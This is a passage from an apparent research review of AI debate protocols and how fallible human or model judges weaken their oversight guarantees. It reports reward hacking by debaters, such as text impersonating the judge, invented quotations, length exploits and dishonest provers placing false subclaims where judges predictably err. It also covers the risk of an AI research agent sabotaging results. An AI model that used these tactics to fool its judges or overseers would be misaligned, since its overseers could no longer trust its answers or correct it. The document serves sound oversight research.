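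The way they labeled subclaims may have contributed too. By their description, the judge's verdict on the last subclaim also determined the labels of the others on the path. A wrong answer can rest on ten subclaims of which nine are true, and if the debate ends at one of the nine, the wrong answer would be labeled correct. An estimator that learned from such labels would get worse at recognizing obfuscated arguments.

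The experiment also left out parts of the protocol that the theorem relies on. The estimator learned from its Brier score alone, without the consistency reward that ties its probability for a claim to its probabilities for the subclaims. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a single model and an ordinary debate, but report no results for either. They also give no final accuracy on the reading questions.

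Their proposed next steps would help identify the cause. The first is to train the estimator on subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, until it is well calibrated. The prover would then train against a fixed estimator, and finally the two would train together. If a capable model still failed at the last stage, that would be much better evidence of a mismatch. No published study seems to have tried this with a larger model.

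### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

Larger models can learn from debate when the judge gives only simple verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticize its own solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge named a winner eight times for each debate, without being asked for a probability. The share of votes became the reward, so a solver with six votes out of eight earned 0.75.

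Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by how closely its verdicts tracked the true answers. Without a critic, accuracy fell steadily as the solver learned tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. Adding a critic kept accuracy stable for much longer, but the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so they had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed.

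Changing the form of the verdict did not help. Allowing draws worked no better than training without a critic. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, again without a critic, the solver exploited it faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. This counts against the hope that comparisons are harder to manipulate, but the judge was an AI comparing whole solutions, which is a different task from a person comparing two subclaims.

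Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead took a graded score from the judge's token probabilities, because repeated verdicts would have left many solutions tied at, for example, five votes out of five. This required a judge that answers in a single word without reasoning first. The finer score could still be exploited. On a small set of programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge scored highest raised the score but lowered the share that were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect.

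*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts on programming and logic problems, without training the debaters. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. There was no benefit for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without checking it.

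Across these studies, the judge's willingness to check an argument seems to matter more than how finely it grades its answer. A yes-or-no verdict can be enough for training, but debaters will exploit a judge's bias whether the verdict is binary or graded.

### What experiments have not yet measured

None of these training experiments has a person answer the leaf question. Guan and Hou had models answer it, and the other studies asked model judges about whole solutions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* collected 507 decisions from people, but they chose between two statements after reading a debate rather than checking an individual step. Model judges may be poor substitutes for people. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to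 chance.

The experiments do not measure how stable real arguments are. Guan and Hou had the judge repeat its checks to reflect the theory's stability requirement, but this only makes each leaf answer more consistent and does not show how many wrong subclaims would overturn the conclusion. They also had no test set of arguments with hidden flaws, so they could not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

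Measuring stability could take fairly little work. Researchers could have current models break down several thousand claims from code reviews, scientific papers and legal cases into subclaims, and calculate ρ for each step from the aggregation rule and the models' answers. People would have to confirm that the rules were right, but would not need to judge the subclaims. If most of the important arguments had a ρ close to the number of their subclaims, honest provers would get very little reward even with a perfectly calibrated estimator.

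## How accurate the final human answer must be

Debate protocols don't have to ask people for probabilities, but they all rely on people to answer some question. Protocols that work without precise estimates need these answers to be more reliable, in some cases correct more than 99.9% of the time.

### What the theorems assume about the judge

| Protocol | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|
| Checking one disputed step | The judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer counts as correct |
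| Polling people about a step | Each answer is an independent random draw, and the share of people who say yes counts as correct |
| Random checking | The judge gives the correct yes or no at every leaf |
| Prover-estimator debate | The judge gives the correct yes or no at whichever leaf the debate reaches |
| Recorded answers from a single AI | The judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and a small fraction of wrong answers would not change the result |

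A person could meet any of these assumptions without being able to state a calibrated probability. But a calibrated forecaster is allowed to be wrong about one in ten of the things they call 90% likely. A judge who can only say yes or no can't express doubt, and the theorems for random checking and prover-estimator debate require every answer to be correct.

The polling theorem allows for disagreement among raters but not for a mistaken majority. If three quarters of raters see a clear flaw in a caffeine study, then 3/4 is the right answer by definition, even if the study is sound and the raters misread its method.

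The single-AI protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* tolerates some human error, but the AI's false entries count toward the same limit. Suppose the result stays correct when up to 0.5% of the answers are wrong, and people get 0.2% wrong. The verifier then has to catch an AI that falsifies only 0.3% of the record, which takes about 1,500 random checks instead of the 900 needed if people made no errors.

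In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that human judgment is fallible and left open whether debate could work with a judge who gets some questions wrong. These errors might fall on randomly selected questions, or on any limited set of questions, including the worst possible set. How the errors are distributed can matter more than the error rate.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

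The published theorems do not cover a judge who is wrong at a leaf with some probability e, so the following figures are new calculations. They use the argument with three levels of majority votes over 99 papers, each split 66 to 33. Random checking catches a lie in at least 1.7% of runs. If one verdict against Alice is enough to reject the claim, 268 runs give a 99% chance of catching a lie.

Suppose Alice is honest and the judge makes random mistakes 1% of the time. She survives all 268 runs with probability 0.99^268, or about 7%, so she loses a true claim about 93% of the time. To bring her chance of losing below 1%, the judge's error rate would have to be below about 1 in 27,000.

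It is better to count how often Alice loses. An honest Alice loses a share e of the runs. A dishonest Alice loses at least this share:

e + (1 − 2e)/ρ^d

With e at 1%, this is 2.7%, and about 1,400 runs are enough to tell the two rates apart with 99% confidence.

| Judge's error rate | Chance of rejecting an honest Alice if one loss in 268 runs decides | Honest Alice's losses | Dishonest Alice's losses, at least | Runs needed when counting losses |
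|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 560 |
| 1% | 93% | 1% | 2.7% | 1,400 |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 5% | 6.5% | 5,000 |

Counting losses works only if someone knows the judge's error rate and that rate is the same for honest and dishonest arguments. If experiments can only place the rate between 1% and 3%, Alice could lose 2.7% of runs whether she is honest or dishonest.

### Mistakes that debaters can predict

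Some human mistakes are consistent, so a debater can learn to predict them, which can help an honest Alice. Suppose the judge always gets the same 1% of leaf questions wrong, and these are spread evenly through the tree. Alice can label each leaf the way the judge will answer it. Most votes then shift by a paper or two at most, the majorities stay the same, and Alice wins every run, provided the limit on sensitivity leaves a little room. But to win this way, she has to report the judge's false answers at those leaves.

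A dishonest Alice can use the same knowledge to hide a lie. The conclusion of this argument can be false even if only about 0.5% of its leaves are false. A judge who is right about 99.5% of the leaves could be wrong about exactly the false ones, and then no number of runs would expose Alice. She invents the subclaims, so she can search for false ones that people tend to accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

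A dishonest Bob could also exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the true leaves, an honest Alice's tree contains thousands of leaves where Bob would win, and he only needs to steer the debate to one of them. Having a program make the random draw instead of Bob would prevent this. In doubly-efficient debate, a program cannot replace the opponent as easily, because finding a real flaw takes skill. A dishonest opponent could therefore still name a correct step that the judge wrongly rejects.

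### How errors affect bets and polls

In prover-estimator debate, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 0.0044 for the same three-level argument. The final bet has a stake of 1, so even rare mistakes by the judge can cancel the reward. In the completeness proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest prover always says that the estimator's probability for a true subclaim is too low. Suppose the estimator correctly gives a true leaf a 100% chance. The prover gains nothing if the judge says yes and loses 1 if the judge wrongly says no, so its average loss equals the judge's error rate, e. An error rate of 0.44% cancels the reward, and at 1% the honest prover loses 0.0056 per debate on average.

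The prover could avoid this loss by saying that 100% is about right. But a dishonest estimator can also exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an estimator that gives each true leaf a 99% chance matches the judge's answers, so the prover can't gain by betting against those estimates. The 1% doubt can grow by a factor of 3.9 at each level, so the estimator can give the true subclaims one level up a 96% chance, those at the next level 85%, and the whole claim only 41% without contradicting itself. This cuts the honest prover's reward to 0.0018. If the judge were wrong 1.7% of the time, the estimator could give a true claim a 0% chance, and the prover would earn nothing.

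Judges' consistent mistakes can also make a well-trained estimator wrong, because its reward is highest when it predicts the judge's answer. If judges always accept a certain kind of false subclaim, the estimator will learn to give such subclaims a high probability. The prover can then earn the full reward for a false answer that depends on them.

The effect of a shared bias is easier to bound in the polling version of doubly-efficient debate. If the bias shifts the share of people who say yes by at most b on every question, the K-Lipschitz condition limits the shift in the plan's chance of returning yes to about K × b. A plan that would be right two thirds of the time with unbiased raters is still right more than half the time if b is below 1/(6K). This limit is about 17 percentage points if K is 1 and 4 points if K is 4, but less than 0.2 points for the code change, where K is about 95.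 Polling more people doesn't help, because it only measures the biased share more precisely.

### The judge in a safety case

A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that people, or a model that simulates them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are asked in debates.

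Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. This is reasonable because training averages over many debates, but it can take many more runs, as in the case that needed 1,400 instead of 268. The errors are less likely to cancel out when a developer bases a single decision on a few debates.

They worry more about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. The safety case has to limit both how far human judgments depart from the truth and how far the simulated judge departs from real people. Trial debates could provide evidence about the human errors. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can look for known biases but may miss others.

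Buhl and colleagues also say it is hard to know what level of systematic error is low enough. There may be no single level, because some arguments can tolerate many more wrong answers than others.

Even a judge who answers every leaf question correctly can be misled about the whole argument. A debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. For example, "valid input" might mean any text in a subclaim about one function and only numbers in a subclaim about the next. Each subclaim could be true under its own definition even though the functions do not work together. A judge who sees only one leaf would not notice the inconsistency. Cross-examination could expose it, but prover-estimator debate does not include a form of cross-examination that would.

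The safety case covers only questions about AI research that do not involve value judgments, where Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule that allows for such mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own.

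If Alice is lying, Bob can choose the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers. If she is telling the truth, a dishonest Bob can use the same power against her, so she needs an argument that still holds when any fraction ε of the questions is answered wrongly. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists. The three-level argument about 99 papers would still hold if ε were just under 0.5% of the leaves of its tree.

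It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring human accuracy. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to those questions. Developers can see which questions the debates lead to, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

A commenter on the post pointed out the opposite problem, that a small fraction of a very broad range of questions can include everything relevant to one topic. If ε is 1% and password handling accounts for 0.1% of all questions about code, Bob could replace every answer about password handling, and Alice could never establish a true claim about it.

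The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on some questions and see how often their answers differ from the ordinary ones. Another was to raise ε until the AI can no longer make useful progress, then lower it a little. That would set ε by what keeps the AI useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

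Specifying the chosen set is also hard for Bob, because it could contain far too many questions to list. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question separately. Random samples would show whether the copy replaces too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

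Most debate theory is about whether honesty is the best strategy for debaters who already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how many mistakes debaters make while learning how the judge decides from its verdicts, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, one of them proposes an answer, both present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposed answer is false.

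Let d be the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner may have to make when the judge is always right (elsewhere, d is the depth of a tree). Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d, there is a learning problem in which k misjudged rounds can cause a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a method based on majority votes that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average when the debaters cooperate.

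Wrong labels cause far fewer mistakes in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess. k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term, so over a long period the learner's error rate approaches the labels' error rate. Suppose the judge gets 1% of 10,000 rounds wrong and d is 10. An ordinary learner would make somewhat more than 100 mistakes, while debaters might make on the order of 1,000, which is 10% of their answers.

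A simple example from the paper shows how misjudged rounds can prevent learning. The right answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, and the debaters must find out which. Each question has four possible pairs of arguments, and one of these pairs leads the judge to the wrong verdict. If the judge makes no other errors, a suitable strategy leads to fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debates continue.

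Now suppose that in a third of the rounds, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue. Debaters who choose their arguments at random get a wrong verdict in 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 of the rounds, so they learn nothing from the verdicts and can only guess. Over 3k rounds, k of them misjudged, they will make 1.5k mistakes on average.

An error rate of one third is very high. If only one round in ten went wrong this way, about two thirds of the verdicts would still be right, and the debaters would soon learn the answer. The result for k × d is also a worst case, with judges that Lechner and colleagues constructed for the proof, so it does not predict how language models would learn. But it means that developers cannot assume that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will produce an AI system that is wrong about 1% of the time.

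### Making the answers more reliable

The most direct remedy is to end debates at easier questions. UK AISI describes the basic idea of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgment. For example, a person is much less likely to err when looking up a version number than when judging whether a whole function is correct.

However, every extra level can amplify errors further. A fourth level of 66 to 33 votes would multiply ρ^d by 3.9, so it makes the debate safer only if people's error rate on the new leaf questions is less than about a quarter of the old rate. Replacing a difficult judgment with a simple lookup could easily reduce the error rate that much, but replacing it with 99 slightly easier judgments might not. Buhl and colleagues also suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block certain types of claims that people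 are likely to get wrong.

Another remedy, which *How to Avoid Debate* suggests, is to rephrase the question, or to ask several people and take the majority answer. If 15 people are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is wrong about once in 30,000 questions. That is accurate enough for the strict rule, which rejects Alice if she loses any of 268 runs, but it takes about 4,000 answers. Asking the other 14 people only when the first finds against Alice would cut the total to about 700 answers when Alice is honest, even with 30 extra runs to make up for lies that the first person misses.

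Majority voting amplifies errors that most people make. If 60% of people get a question wrong, the majority vote of nine people chosen at random is wrong 73% of the time, and that of 101 people is wrong 98% of the time. Irving and Askell (2019) made this point about voting in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and suspected that debate might behave similarly, helping judges above some threshold of ability correct their biases and amplifying the biases of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on, or whether there is a clear threshold.

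"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" called for experiments in which people play all the roles, so that researchers could study judges before AI systems were good enough to debate. These experiments could show whether training helps judges, whether good judges in one subject are also good in another, and which kinds of questions people answer best. For example, people may reason better about "10 in 1,000" than about "1%". The debaters would need practice too, because an honest debater who beats unskilled liars might still lose to skilled ones.

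In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson present sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest expert did not know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, the organizers let a judge ask questions throughout. A protocol that shows the judge a single leaf question may also need to let the judge ask for clarification.

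Experiments with current AI systems could make human judges look better than they will be later. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. They found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Confirming the accuracy that the strictest rule requires would also take a very large experiment. To be 95% confident that a judge's error rate is below 1 in 27,000, researchers would need about 80,000 correct answers in a row. With a panel of 15, they could easily check that each member is right 90% of the time. But to rule out rare questions that fool most of the panel, they would still have to test the whole panel on about 80,000 questions, preferably ones chosen by debaters trained to find the panel's mistakes.
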